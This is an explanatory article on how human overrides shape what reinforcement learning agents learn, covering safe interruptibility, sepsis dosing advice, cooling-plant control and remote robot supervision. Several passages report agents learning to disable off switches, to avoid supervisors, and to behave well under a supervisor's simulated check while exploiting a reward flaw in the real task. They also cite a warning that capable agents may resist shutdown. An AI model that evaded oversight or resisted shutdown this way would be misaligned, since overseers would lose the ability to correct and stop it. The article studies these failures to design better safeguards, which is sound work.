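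*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that receives a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside when it rains, a person has to shut it down and carry it in, so it earns nothing. Going outside therefore earns 0.5 on average, which is less than sorting. The robot learns to stay indoors, even though its designers gave the outdoor job a higher reward because it matters more.

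Orseau and Armstrong want the agent to learn as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. They call an agent *safely interruptible* if the policy it follows between interruptions still approaches the best policy for the uninterrupted task. Such an agent does not learn to prevent or seek interruptions.

"Safely Interruptible Agents" (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) begins by treating an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's policy, not as an event in its surroundings. When someone presses a robot's stop button, "stop" is recorded as an action the robot took. Whether this is enough to keep interruptions from biasing what the agent learns depends on the learning algorithm.

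### The short route and the detour

Suppose a delivery robot at a junction can take a short route for a reward of 10 or a detour for a reward of 8. A supervisor at a gate halfway along the short route stops the robot half the time, and a stopped trip earns no reward. Rewards are not discounted.

A learner that maximises total observed reward takes the detour, because the detour yields 8 and the short route yields an average of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5.

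Q-learning, a standard off-policy method, estimates a value for each action in each state. At the gate, it learns that "go on" is worth 10 and "stop" is worth 0, because it records each result under the action that the robot carried out. The target for the short route is then the value of the best action at the gate:

Q(junction, short route) = max(10, 0) = 10

Q-learning therefore compares 10 with 8, so the robot keeps taking the short route however often the supervisor stops it. It earns 3 less per trip than it would on the detour.

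A related method, Sarsa, computes its target from the value of the action the robot carried out next. At the gate, that action was "stop" half the time, so the target averages 5 and the robot takes the detour. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that ordinary Sarsa is not. Their Safe Sarsa replaces the executed action in the target with one drawn from the agent's own policy. Under that policy the robot would continue through the gate, so the short route is worth 10 again.

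These results depend on the software correctly logging what the robot did. If it logs "go on" when the supervisor has stopped the robot, the value of "go on" drops to 5 and the Q-learning robot takes the detour too.

### The chosen policy and the executed one

Researchers usually describe a reinforcement learning task as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving from one state to another. This model assumes that the agent's chosen action is the one that happens. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, drop that assumption. Their *modified-action Markov decision process* adds a function

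P_A(a | π, s)

which gives the probability that action a happens in state s when the agent's policy is π. They call π the *virtual policy* and the resulting behaviour the *empirical policy*. At the gate, the delivery robot's virtual policy always goes on, while its empirical policy goes on half the time. The function can depend on the whole policy, so the model also covers a supervisor who tests the agent in simulation before letting it act.

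An agent can adapt to overrides in two ways. It can move to states where overrides limit it less, for example by disabling an off switch, or it can change its policy so that it no longer triggers overrides. Langlois and Everitt say that an algorithm has an incentive to adapt in one of these ways if it favours policies that do so. The term "incentive" doesn't imply that the agent has a motive.

They tested four algorithms in two small grid worlds. In one, a supervisor may stop the agent unless the agent first disables its off switch. In the other, a bottle of whisky on the agent's path gives a small reward but makes many of the agent's later actions random. The last column of the table shows how the same reasoning applies to the delivery robot.

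| Algorithm | Type | How it values the future | Disables off switch | Drinks whisky | Delivery route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Off-policy | Best available action | No | Yes | Short |
| Virtual Sarsa | On-policy | Action its own policy would choose | No | Yes | Short |
| Empirical Sarsa | On-policy | Action actually executed | Yes | No | Detour |
| Evolution strategies | On-policy | Total reward of each policy tried | Yes | No | Detour |

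Whether a learning agent adapts to overrides depends on whether its estimate of future reward includes them. Earlier researchers had suggested that on-policy methods, which learn about the policy they are currently following, adapt to overrides and off-policy methods ignore them. Virtual Sarsa, which uses the same idea as Safe Sarsa, is a counterexample because it is on-policy but ignores overrides, like Q-learning.

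The two algorithms that adapt behaved differently in a third test. The reward had a flaw that the agent could exploit, and a supervisor simulated the agent's policy before allowing it to do the real task. Empirical Sarsa avoided the real task. Evolution strategies found a policy that behaved well in the simulation and exploited the flaw in the real task, which earned the most reward. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa kept trying to exploit the flaw, and the supervisor kept stopping them. Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa arguably preferable despite their low reward, because their behaviour shows the supervisor that the reward is wrong.

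An agent that ignores overrides and other changes to its actions also ignores damage to itself, as the whisky test shows. In that test, designers can avoid the problem by logging the action the agent intended instead of the one that happened. The algorithm then treats the whisky's effect as part of the environment and learns to avoid the whisky.

### What the theory leaves out

The proofs for Q-learning and Sarsa require the agent to try every action in every state infinitely many times. A supervisor who always blocks an action makes this impossible. Orseau and Armstrong therefore let the stop button fail at random, with a probability that shrinks over time. In one of their schedules, the probability of failure after t steps is c/ln(t), where c is at most 1. With c = 1, the button still fails about 7% of the time after a million steps. A smaller c makes the button more reliable but slows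 exploration of the blocked actions. If those actions are catastrophic, engineers won't want the agent to explore them at all.

The proofs also assume a table with a separate entry for every state and action, so the guarantees don't carry over to neural networks, which use the same weights in every state. Even in the small off-switch test, some runs of Virtual Sarsa fluctuated between leaving the switch alone and disabling it. Langlois and Everitt think this was probably because they used a fixed learning rate, while their proof requires one that shrinks over time.

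*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) questions the diagrams from which Langlois and Everitt derive incentives, because one diagram can describe systems with different incentives. This criticism doesn't affect the convergence proofs or the grid-world results. The paper also points out that the training process adapts to changes in the environment, while a frozen policy generally does not. A frozen policy therefore learns nothing from being overridden, but it may still avoid supervision in ways it learned during training.

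Orseau and Armstrong also address the concern that a highly capable agent would resist being shut down. They prove that an idealised agent able to learn any deterministic computable environment can be made safely interruptible, in a weaker sense that allows occasional lapses, so resistance is not inevitable. But the proof doesn't cover the methods engineers use to train large models, and Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether all policy-search methods can easily be made safely interruptible.

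*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that a sufficiently capable agent may resist or circumvent shutdown to preserve its goals. It recommends building the stop mechanism outside the agent's reasoning loop, where the agent cannot tamper with it. The warning is about future behaviour and is not an experimental result. The precaution is useful whether or not the training algorithm ignores overrides.

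### Learning to rely on a rescue

Suppose the supervisor stops the delivery robot at the gate whenever a forklift is crossing, which is half the time. The robot's sensors don't detect the forklift, and a collision has a reward of −100. Without a supervisor, the short route is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 100 = −45. But the robot has only continued past the gate when the way was clear, so Q-learning still values the short route at 10. Once the supervisor leaves, the robot will collide with a forklift on half its trips.

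Better sensors would let the robot distinguish a clear path from one blocked by a forklift, but it would still have no record of what happens if it drives on when a forklift is there. A neural network would have to guess the outcome from trips on which the way was clear. So although a learner that ignores overrides doesn't avoid the supervisor, it can fail to learn why the supervisor stepped in.

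An agent can also come to rely on takeovers when long ones inflate its critic's estimates, as can happen in HIL-SERL. That critic estimates future value using the action its own policy would choose, as Virtual Sarsa does, so in theory takeovers shouldn't inflate its estimates. But a short training run may include too few of the policy's own attempts at the task to correct them.

Researchers have studied the same problem with *run-time assurance*, automatic overrides that monitor a system and intervene to keep it safe. *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022) tested several versions with on-policy and off-policy algorithms and concluded that training with run-time assurance "always runs the risk of forming dependence".

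*Learning When to Act* (2026) disabled both an automatic override and the penalty that came with it. A measure of the system's deviation from its target state rose from 2.95 to 5.81 in a task of balancing a pole on a cart, and from 2.33 to 6.99 for a simulated quadrotor. Because the override and penalty were removed together, these figures don't show how much of the increase came from losing the override alone.

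Relying on an override is less of a problem if the override is permanent. In *FAITH* (2026), the policy trains with a safety filter in place and learns how the filter changes its commands. Without this part of the training, the policy earned less reward and was slightly less safe, possibly because it proposed more unsafe actions. A policy that will always run behind a filter should therefore learn to work with it. A human supervisor may leave or look away, so a policy trained under one should also learn to propose safe actions on its own.

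### Penalising overrides

A penalty teaches the agent that a blocked proposal was bad. Suppose the delivery robot loses 30 points each time the supervisor stops it at the gate, and the software assigns the penalty to the proposed action, "go on". That action is now worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 30 = −10. A robot trained with Q-learning therefore takes the detour, and will keep taking it after the supervisor leaves. Saunders and colleagues' blocking scheme and RLIF both use penalties in this way.

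But the penalty also gives a Q-learning agent the incentive that safe interruptibility was meant to remove. The agent can reduce its penalties by avoiding forklifts or by avoiding the supervisor, and the reward doesn't distinguish between the two. The Road Runner agent escaped its penalties by dying where the blocker didn't detect the danger. If the supervisor stops the robot for an unrelated reason, such as a technician working near the gate for a week, the penalty still teaches the robot to avoid a good route.

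Avoiding interventions may also be easier than doing the task. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, trained a simulated spacecraft to land under a supervisor who stopped it if it descended too fast near the ground. With RLIF, the craft learned to avoid interventions by staying away from the ground, because the supervisor's stops prevented crashes but did not reward landing.

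Their own method, RIFT, starts with an earlier policy that already has some skill at the task. At each step it subtracts

chance of an intervention + ω × distance from the earlier policy

where distance measures how much the two policies' probabilities of choosing each action differ, and ω sets how much that difference matters. Hovering and landing can both avoid interventions, but if the earlier policy usually tried to land, hovering costs more. RIFT learned to land, and it consistently outperformed RLIF across the simulated tasks. The advantage was greatest when interventions revealed little about the task and the earlier policy was good.

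RIFT needs an earlier policy that contains information about the task. Pronovost and colleagues also tried one that had learned only to avoid interventions. That policy succeeded nearly half the time, and RIFT barely changed its success rate. They have tested the method only with simulated supervisors, not with people.

### Masking overridden steps

Another remedy is to leave overridden steps out of part of the training. Suppose a drone's policy proposes turning left into another aircraft, the supervisor turns right instead, and the flight goes well. If the algorithm credits the proposed left turn with this result, it makes that turn more likely.

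In *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026) keep a simulated drone's policy from receiving credit or blame for proposed actions that were never carried out. They train the drone with PPO, an on-policy algorithm that makes an action more likely if it turned out better than the critic expected. On overridden steps, they set that difference, called the *advantage*, to zero. The critic still learns from these steps because it has to estimate the rewards that follow them.

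Overrides still affect what the agent learns under masking, because the steps before an override keep their advantage, which includes the rewards that came afterwards. In the delivery example, the robot chooses its own route at the junction, and the short route still has an average reward of 5. A robot trained with PPO would therefore probably take the detour. Similarly, a drone that flies towards danger may receive credit for the supervisor's skilful escape.

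Deleting every interrupted attempt wouldn't solve this. Orseau and Armstrong warn that it is also likely to bias learning. In the forklift example, only the trips when the way was clear would remain, and the short route would again appear to be worth 10.

### After the agent regains control

Conrad and colleagues found another way an override can cause harm. Their drone has to avoid ten moving aircraft using incomplete sensor data, so its policy includes a memory that summarises what it has observed. During an override, the memory keeps updating while someone else steers. As a result, the policy can choose worse actions when it regains control than it would have without the interruption.

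The researchers ran flights in pairs with the same starting conditions and random events, and interrupted only one flight in each pair. They left out pairs with a collision during the override or within 1.5 seconds of its end, so that the results didn't reflect a supervisor handing back control just before a crash. In 15% of the remaining pairs, the interrupted flight later had a collision and the other did not. In 23%, the interrupted flight failed to complete a mission that the other completed. These failures occurred even though the drone had encountered overrides in training.

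The drone's memory caused part of the problem. Copying the memory from an interrupted flight into an uninterrupted one, without changing the drone's position, raised the collision rate by 4.6%. Clearing the memory after the override made collisions more frequent, because it also removed useful information. A test of repeated overrides compared pairs of flights, one interrupted and one not. Only the interrupted flight failed in about 30% of pairs with four half-second interruptions, and in 48% of pairs with a single two-second interruption.

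The most effective remedy was to include in the policy's input whether someone had replaced its last action and what action it had proposed, and to process this information separately from the sensor data. Three designs that did this reduced the collision figure from 15% to between 4% and 6%, without making uninterrupted flights worse. A human operator then interrupted 40 simulated flights with each design. In 21% to 25% of pairs, the interrupted flight failed while its uninterrupted counterpart succeeded, compared with about 65% without the new designs. Because there was only one operator and the main experiments used a two-dimensional simulation, it is too early to say how well this would work on real aircraft.

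### Testing without the supervisor

Engineers can also test whether a policy relies on its supervisor or avoids them by freezing the policy and running it from the same starting points with and without supervision. If it fails more often without the supervisor, it probably relies on being rescued. If it takes a different route when the supervisor is present, even before any override, it may have learned to avoid them. Luo and colleagues ran their final tests of HIL-SERL with nobody at the controls, which checks for reliance but not for avoidance.

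The intervention rate cannot replace these tests, because it also falls when the agent learns to avoid supervised areas. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) recommends that researchers also report what triggers an intervention, who has the authority to respond and how quickly they can act. According to the paper, late interventions can fail to prevent a dangerous contact, while overly cautious ones can keep the agent from learning the limits of its competence.

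Removing the supervisor is dangerous if the policy relies on them, so engineers can run the first tests in simulation or on a closed course. They can also keep the override active and count how often the policy proposes something unsafe, as Saunders and colleagues did with attempts to enter the forbidden zone in Pong. A delivery robot that proposes driving into the forklift's path on half its trips is not ready to work alone, even if it has never had a collision.

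These remedies can work against each other. A penalty makes the robot less likely to rely on rescue but gives it an incentive to avoid the supervisor. An algorithm that ignores overrides removes that incentive but may never learn to avoid the forklift. The signal that helps the drone recover from an override also indicates that someone is supervising the flight, so the drone's policy could learn to behave differently when nobody is.

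How training should treat an override depends partly on why the supervisor stepped in. A stop for a forklift should carry a penalty, because it teaches the robot something it needs to know when it works alone. A stop for a visiting technician should not affect what the robot learns. The training software needs a record of the reason for each stop so that it can treat the two differently.

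## Recommending before acting in hospitals and industrial plants

In most of the systems described so far, the agent acts unless somebody stops it. In hospitals, the policy can instead recommend a dose, which the patient receives only if a doctor prescribes it. The policy also learns from the records of earlier patients, so it doesn't have to experiment on patients to learn a treatment's effects. Some industrial plants began with a similar arrangement and later let the software control the equipment directly.

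### Learning from other people's decisions

Learning only from stored data is called *offline reinforcement learning*. Medical researchers have often applied it to sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors treat the failing circulation with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, which raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. According to *Artificial intelligence in health care*, over 40% of patients with septic shock die in hospital, and doctors still disagree about how to balance the two treatments.

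In the training data, the state is a patient's vital signs and test results, the action is the dose the doctors gave, and the reward depends on how the patient did. The agent learns from these records much as a robot learns from its replay buffer. But a robot whose critic overrates a movement can try it, fail, and lower the estimate, while this agent can't try a dose to correct its critic. Standard offline algorithms such as conservative Q-learning therefore keep the policy close to treatments that appear in the records.

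This avoids exposing patients to the agent's exploration, but someone still has to judge whether the policy is good enough before anyone uses it.

### Estimating results that nobody has observed

*Off-policy evaluation* estimates how patients would have done under a new policy from the records of patients whom doctors treated. One common method, importance sampling, gives each patient a weight:

weight = new policy's chance of choosing the treatment given / doctors' chance of choosing it

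The estimate is then the weighted average of the outcomes. Here is a hypothetical example with four patients:

| Patient | Doctors' chance | New policy's chance | Weight | Survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 | No |
| B | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 | Yes |
| C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | No |
| D | 0.05 | 0.9 | 18 | Yes |

Two of the four patients survived, but the estimated survival rate under the new policy is (0.5 + 18) / 20, or 92.5%. If patient D had died, the estimate would have been 2.5%. It depends almost entirely on patient D, who received a treatment that doctors seldom gave and the new policy would usually give.

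Researchers measure this problem with the *effective sample size*, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. In the example it is 400 / 325.5, so the four patients provide about as much information as 1.2 equally weighted ones.

The problem is worse in real treatment, which involves many decisions, because a patient's weight is the product of the ratios for all of them. Suppose doctors decide on a dose every four hours for three days and choose the new policy's preferred dose half the time. Only one patient in 262,144 would match the policy at all 18 decisions.

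*Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026) evaluated a policy for prescribing drugs against blood clots after a stroke. The evaluation used 44,894 patients but had an effective sample size of 93.6, or 0.21%, compared with a commonly recommended minimum of 10%. In *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026), which used 500 test patients, the effective sample size was 1.0 for a policy that chose at random and 2.1 for an unmodified language model. Both policies were included for comparison with the proposed one.

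### Why giving no treatment can look good

A small sample makes an estimate uncertain, but the estimate can also be wrong in a predictable direction. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) gives the example of a policy that never treats critically ill patients. Doctors almost always treat such patients, so the records of those who died after treatment get weights near zero. Untreated patients, who were mostly less ill, dominate the average, so the policy scores well even though it would be lethal.

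This is a case of *confounding*, in which something that influences the doctor's choice also influences the outcome. The stroke study attributed its policy's apparent improvement to confounding. More records don't remove the problem if doctors relied on something nobody wrote down, such as how ill a patient looked.

The weights also require the probability that doctors would choose each treatment, which researchers have to estimate. *Case-based off-policy policy evaluation using prototype learning* (2021) used four models of doctors' behaviour to compare a sepsis policy with one that gives no drugs. It warns that the conditions for a good estimate then rest on untestable assumptions.

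Other methods avoid weights by training a model to predict the new policy's results, but the model has to extrapolate when the policy chooses actions that are rare in the data. Doubly robust methods combine such a model with importance sampling. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) points out that these methods still depend on the effective sample size.

All these methods work best for a policy that makes nearly the same decisions as the doctors it learned from, but such a policy is also the least likely to improve on those decisions.

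### The AI Clinician and its critics

In 2018, researchers at Imperial College London presented the AI Clinician, which recommends doses of fluids and vasopressors for sepsis. According to the university's *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients*, the system learned from the records of 96,000 patients in US intensive care units and used 48 variables, including age and vital signs. The university reported that the system's choice matched or improved on the doctors' decision 98% of the time. The researchers calculated that figure from records, because no doctor had yet treated a patient on the system's advice.

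Jeter and colleagues questioned in 2019 whether the system had learned good treatment at all. The developers replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019) that their evaluation used every stretch of treatment in which the doctors and the policy agreed, whether the patient did well or badly, and that nothing indicated a bias towards the least sick patients. But they acknowledged that off-policy evaluation is very difficult.

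They also defended their confidence intervals, which came from bootstrapping, a method that repeats the calculation on many random resamples of the patients. Bootstrapping measures how much the result depends on which patients are in the data, but it can't show what would have happened under treatments that none of them received.

Another weakness is how researchers prepare the records. Hospital staff measure and treat patients at irregular times, and most researchers average the data into fixed blocks, often of four hours for sepsis. Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, examined how this affects the records of 12,238 intensive care patients on insulin infusions. When staff raised the insulin rate because of high blood glucose, they typically did so within 14 minutes, so both events usually fell into the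 same block. To keep later measurements from influencing an earlier decision, researchers pair each block's treatment with the measurements from the block before. The high glucose then appears to follow the extra insulin. Even with one-hour blocks, this reversed the order of more than 70% of the paired events.

Frost and colleagues then tested the effects of averaging records in a diabetes simulator with 30 virtual patients. The US Food and Drug Administration accepts this simulator as a substitute for animal studies. A simulated clinician generated treatment records, and three algorithms learned from either the original records or averaged versions. When trained on records averaged over four-hour blocks, all three did worse than the simulated clinician. Yet the results predicted from the averaged records were 1.5 to 3 times better than those the policies achieved.

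With the original timings, two of the algorithms outperformed the simulated clinician, and the evaluation was reasonably accurate. Offline learning can therefore work if the records are faithful. However, the simulator is much simpler than a hospital ward. Its intervals between decisions were also random, whereas real doctors act sooner when a patient gets worse.

The AI Clinician's developers also checked its safety more directly. *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) defined four clinical hazards in sepsis treatment as part of a safety assessment. This avoids having to estimate survival, because a reviewer can recognise a dangerous dose without knowing the best one, but it covers only the listed hazards.

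### Whether doctors reject unsafe advice

If evaluation from records is unreliable, patients' safety depends on the doctor who approves the dose. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) tested this safeguard with 38 intensive care doctors in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*. Each doctor examined six simulated patients in a mock ward with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. The doctor prescribed fluids and a vasopressor for the next hour, saw a recommendation on a screen, and could then change the prescription. Finally, the doctor said whether they would stop the recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out.

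The researchers wrote all the advice themselves instead of using a real AI system. Two of the six recommendations given to each doctor were unsafe, with extremely high or low doses. The doctors would have stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones.

The 92% figure for unsafe advice in the study's summary includes cases where the doctor didn't stop the advice but asked for a senior opinion. A senior colleague would probably have stopped it, but the experiment didn't test that. The 29% figure for safe advice doesn't include such requests, so comparing the two figures overstates how well the doctors distinguished safe advice from unsafe advice.

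On a real ward, the rate may be even lower than 83%. The doses in the study were extreme, and a third of the advice was unsafe. The doctors had no time pressure and knew that the system had never been tested prospectively. A system good enough to deploy would seldom be wrong in daily use, and supervisors become complacent when errors are rare.

If one recommendation in 100 were unsafe and the doctors behaved as they did in the experiment, then out of 10,000 recommendations they would stop 83 unsafe ones and let 17 through. They would also stop 2,871 safe ones, about 35 for every unsafe one they stopped.

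Some of those refusals would keep patients from getting a better treatment. Festor and colleagues point out that a system meant to improve on current care will sometimes recommend something the team would not have done, and the doctor then has to judge whether it is better or harmful. Doctors in the study disagreed widely about the right doses, even when they had identical information. The recommendations that differ most from normal practice could bring the largest improvement, but they also have the least support in the records, and doctors are probably most likely to refuse them.

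Advice can also affect treatment in ways other than being approved. The doctors changed their own prescription in 46% of cases after seeing the recommendation. Junior doctors asked for a second opinion in 70% of cases, compared with 28% for senior doctors. In one of each doctor's unsafe cases, the nurse tried up to three times to change the doctor's decision. Two junior doctors who had meant to stop the unsafe advice gave in to the nurse.

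The screen also displayed four kinds of explanation, including the factors that most influenced the recommendation. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, tracked the gaze of 19 doctors in this setting. The doctors looked at the AI screen an average of 962 times when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe, but almost all of the difference came from looks at the recommendation itself. Looks at each explanation rose only from 75 to 94, and the sample was too small to tell whether that rise was due to chance. The doctors rated the explanations as useful, but their ratings did not correlate with how much they looked at the explanations. A hospital that wants to know whether explanations help should therefore measure doctors' decisions as well as ask for their opinions.

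### From records to real patients

Few policies have been tried on patients. Frost and colleagues reviewed 50 studies of offline reinforcement learning in healthcare from 2016 to 2026. Forty-five relied only on historical records and two used a simulator. The other three ran prospective trials with people, none concerning sepsis. They dealt with insulin dosing, brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease, and digital therapy for incontinence after prostate surgery.

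The AI Clinician is moving towards clinical use in stages. The Health Research Authority's *AI Clinician XP1* describes a study in two groups of British public hospitals in which the system runs in *shadow mode*. It makes recommendations from patients' data, which off-duty doctors review but the doctors on duty don't see. The protocol, Imperial College London's *Passive evaluation in operational environment of the AI Clinician decision support system*, lists operational robustness and technical reliability as the aims.

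Shadow mode can expose a broken data connection or an absurd dose without risk to patients, but it can't show whether the recommendations would have helped, because patients still receive only what their doctors chose. Off-policy evaluation has the same limitation.

The next study, Imperial College London's *AI Clinician XP2*, would use the system with real patients in four intensive care units, where senior doctors could see its advice. It would test feasibility before a large randomised trial, with a planned enrolment of 64 participants, including both doctors and patients. In early 2026, more than seven years after the original publication, the registry still listed the study as not yet enrolling.

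That trial would have to be large because many sepsis patients survive poor treatment and many die despite good treatment. If a policy cut mortality from 40% to 35%, the trial would need about 2,900 patients, by a standard calculation, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Patient records can help doctors even without a machine that advises on each patient. The OVISS study used reinforcement learning to find when doctors should add vasopressin, a second vasopressor, in septic shock. CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality* reports that starting it earlier was associated with 19% lower odds of death in hospital. For a patient with a 40% risk of death, that would correspond to a risk of about 35%. Natalie Achamallah, a critical care doctor, told the magazine that the result supports starting earlier, which guidelines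 already favour, but doesn't show that reinforcement learning makes such decisions better than clinicians do. Doctors can examine a rule like this and test it in a trial, but until a trial is done, confounding could explain the result.

Reinforcement learning has advanced further in insulin dosing, partly because glucose responds within hours and is easy to measure. *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) used records of 12,981 hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. The dosing policy was trained on a network that predicted how a patient's glucose would respond, instead of on people. A second training objective kept the policy's doses within the range that clinicians used.

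The policy and 15 physicians then chose insulin doses for 40 past cases, and an expert panel supplied the reference doses. The policy's average error was 1.18 units, compared with 1.46 for junior physicians, 1.27 for intermediate ones and 0.95 for senior ones. This measures agreement with the panel, so it can't show whether the policy's doses would have been better than the panel's.

Finally, in a feasibility trial with 16 patients, average daily glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L. The trial had no comparison group, so some of the fall might have happened with ordinary hospital care. No patient had a severe episode of low blood sugar, but with so few patients the true rate could be as high as 17%, at 95% confidence. The network that simulated patients was off by about 2.1 mmol/L on average, roughly a third of the width of the target range, so somebody needs to keep measuring glucose whatever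 the policy predicts.

Performance can also drop at a new hospital. *A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery* reports average dosing errors of 0.9 units for its policy and 1.97 for clinicians on its internal test data. On external data the errors were 1.90 and 2.24, so the policy's advantage shrank by about two-thirds.

### From advice to control in cooling plants

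Google's data centres need large amounts of cooling, and the best settings depend on the weather, the servers' load and the equipment. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) describes the system that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, developed to choose these settings. Every five minutes it collects data from thousands of sensors, uses neural networks to predict the effects of possible cooling actions, and selects the settings that use the least energy within safety constraints. At first it only recommended settings, which human operators reviewed. Google later let it act directly within limits, and operators could take back control.

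The schedule helps explain the change. Settings that change every five minutes require 288 decisions a day, and an operator who spent one minute on each would need almost five hours. The doctors in Nagendran and colleagues' simulation took 5.4 minutes per patient. An operator who took as long would still be reviewing one recommendation when the next arrived.

Whether this system is reinforcement learning is less certain. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) doesn't treat it as a confirmed case without a public primary source, because the controller may be using predictive control. A predictive controller uses a model to predict the results of its options and picks the best one, and it need not have learned a policy from rewards. The handover from advice to control is instructive either way, but the energy savings may not be evidence for reinforcement learning.

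The survey does accept a later project in ordinary commercial buildings. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022), by DeepMind, Google and the building-management company Trane Technologies, reports energy savings of about 9% and 13% in live experiments at two sites. These buildings are harder to control than a data centre because demand shifts as people come and go and several chillers have to work together. Two field experiments are limited evidence, and they don't show how such a controller performs over years.

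### Limits, margins and a way back

The controller in these buildings has two kinds of limit. *Action constraints* apply to its own commands, such as the lowest water temperature it may request, and software can guarantee them by removing every forbidden option. *Observation constraints* apply to later sensor readings, such as a room's temperature, which the controller can only predict. Each observation constraint has its own time horizon.

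The controller therefore adds a pessimistic margin to its predictions. Suppose the cooling water must stay below 8°C and the model predicts that an action will bring it to 7.4°C. With a margin of 0.4°C, the controller treats the prediction as 7.8°C and allows the action. If the model is less certain and the margin is 0.8°C, the controller treats the prediction as 8.2°C and rejects the action.

If no action passes, the existing controller takes over. This fallback is one of a plant's main advantages, because a conventional controller has usually run the plant safely for years. It avoids the problem that arises when stopping a robot or car is itself dangerous.

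But the margin protects the building only if the prediction model is roughly accurate. A model that is wrong with high confidence lets bad actions through and may trigger the fallback too late or not at all, so a plant still needs alarms and cut-outs that read the sensors directly.

Some companies train the policy on a *digital twin*, a simulation of one particular installation. The Canadian telecommunications company TELUS did this for sites where cooling uses about 40% of the energy. In 2019, Siemens Energy and the Dubai utility DEWA developed a gas turbine controller based on a digital twin. Engineers can check a twin against measurements from the same machine, whereas no one has an equally reliable simulation of an individual patient with sepsis.

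### Where approval is a real check

Hospitals and plants can hand over control in similar stages:

| Stage | Hospital example | Plant example | What people can learn from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past data or simulation | AI Clinician, 2018 | TELUS's digital twin | Whether the policy makes gross errors, if the data or simulator is accurate |
| Shadow mode | AI Clinician XP1 | Policy runs beside the old controller | Whether the software works on live data, and where it disagrees with current practice |
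| Advice that a person approves | AI Clinician XP2 (planned) | Google's early cooling system | How people respond, and what happens when they follow the advice |
| Direct control within limits | None of the sepsis systems | Google's later system; two commercial buildings | What the policy's own decisions lead to |

Plants can move through these stages faster because their errors are easier to see. Sensors show changes in temperature and energy use within minutes, and engineers can compare the old and new controllers by switching between them in the same building. In a hospital, an unsuitable vasopressor dose may look normal, and doctors can't treat the same patient twice to find out which dose was better. A cooling policy that performs badly within its limits mostly wastes electricity, while a sepsis policy can kill a patient with a dose that is inside the normal range but wrong for that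 patient.

Responsibility depends on who or what controls the decision. A doctor who approves a recommended dose is responsible for that decision about the patient, even when there isn't time to check the reasons behind the recommendation. When a system controls a plant directly, nobody approves the individual settings. Responsibility then rests mainly with the company and the engineers who chose the limits, tested the fallback and decided when to use the system. They can do this work without time pressure, but they have to anticipate the dangerous situations.

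Having a doctor approve each recommendation individually is worthwhile if the harm it prevents outweighs the time it takes and the harm from mistaken refusals. That depends on the doctor forming their own judgement. In the experiment by Festor and colleagues, each doctor prescribed a dose before seeing the recommendation. If a hospital required the same, the doctor would notice a large disagreement, and the hospital would have a record of what the doctor would have done alone. However, this extra step would take time with every patient, which removes part of the reason for having the system.

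A hospital can also look for signs that approval has become a formality, such as doctors accepting nearly every recommendation within seconds. A high acceptance rate alone is weak evidence, since the advice may be good. Checking whether doctors reject deliberately unsafe recommendations would be a better test, but a hospital can do that safely only in simulation.

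## Supervising deployed robots and driverless cars from a distance

Warehouse robots and driverless taxis need help only occasionally, so a small group of people can support a whole fleet over the internet. *Remote assistance* is help that a person gives a deployed machine from a distance, either by advising it or by driving it directly, though most companies use the term only for advice. A machine that needs help sends a request, so its safety depends on how long the answer takes and what the machine does while it waits.

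### How long a robot waits

If each robot in a warehouse asks for help once an hour on average, and each request takes an average of two minutes, thirty robots would create an average of 60 minutes of work an hour. One supervisor could not look after all thirty, because some requests would arrive while the supervisor was busy with another robot.

The simplest queueing model assumes that requests arrive independently at a steady average rate and that the time each one takes also varies at random. The mean wait before help begins is then

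wait = s × u / (1 − u)

where s is the average length of a request and u the share of time the supervisor is busy.

| Robots | Supervisor busy | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 40% | 1.3 minutes |
| 15 | 50% | 2 minutes |
| 24 | 80% | 8 minutes |
| 28 | 93% | 28 minutes |
| 30 or more | 100% | Grows without limit |

Doubling the fleet from 12 to 24 robots makes the wait six times as long. The model overstates the wait somewhat for small fleets, because a robot that is already waiting doesn't send new requests.

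Supervisors can shorten the wait by sharing a queue. When two supervisors share 48 robots, each is still busy 80% of the time, but the mean wait drops from 8 minutes to 3.6. With ten supervisors and 240 robots, it is about 25 seconds. If further training halves the number of requests per robot, a supervisor with 24 robots can answer as quickly as one with 12 could before.

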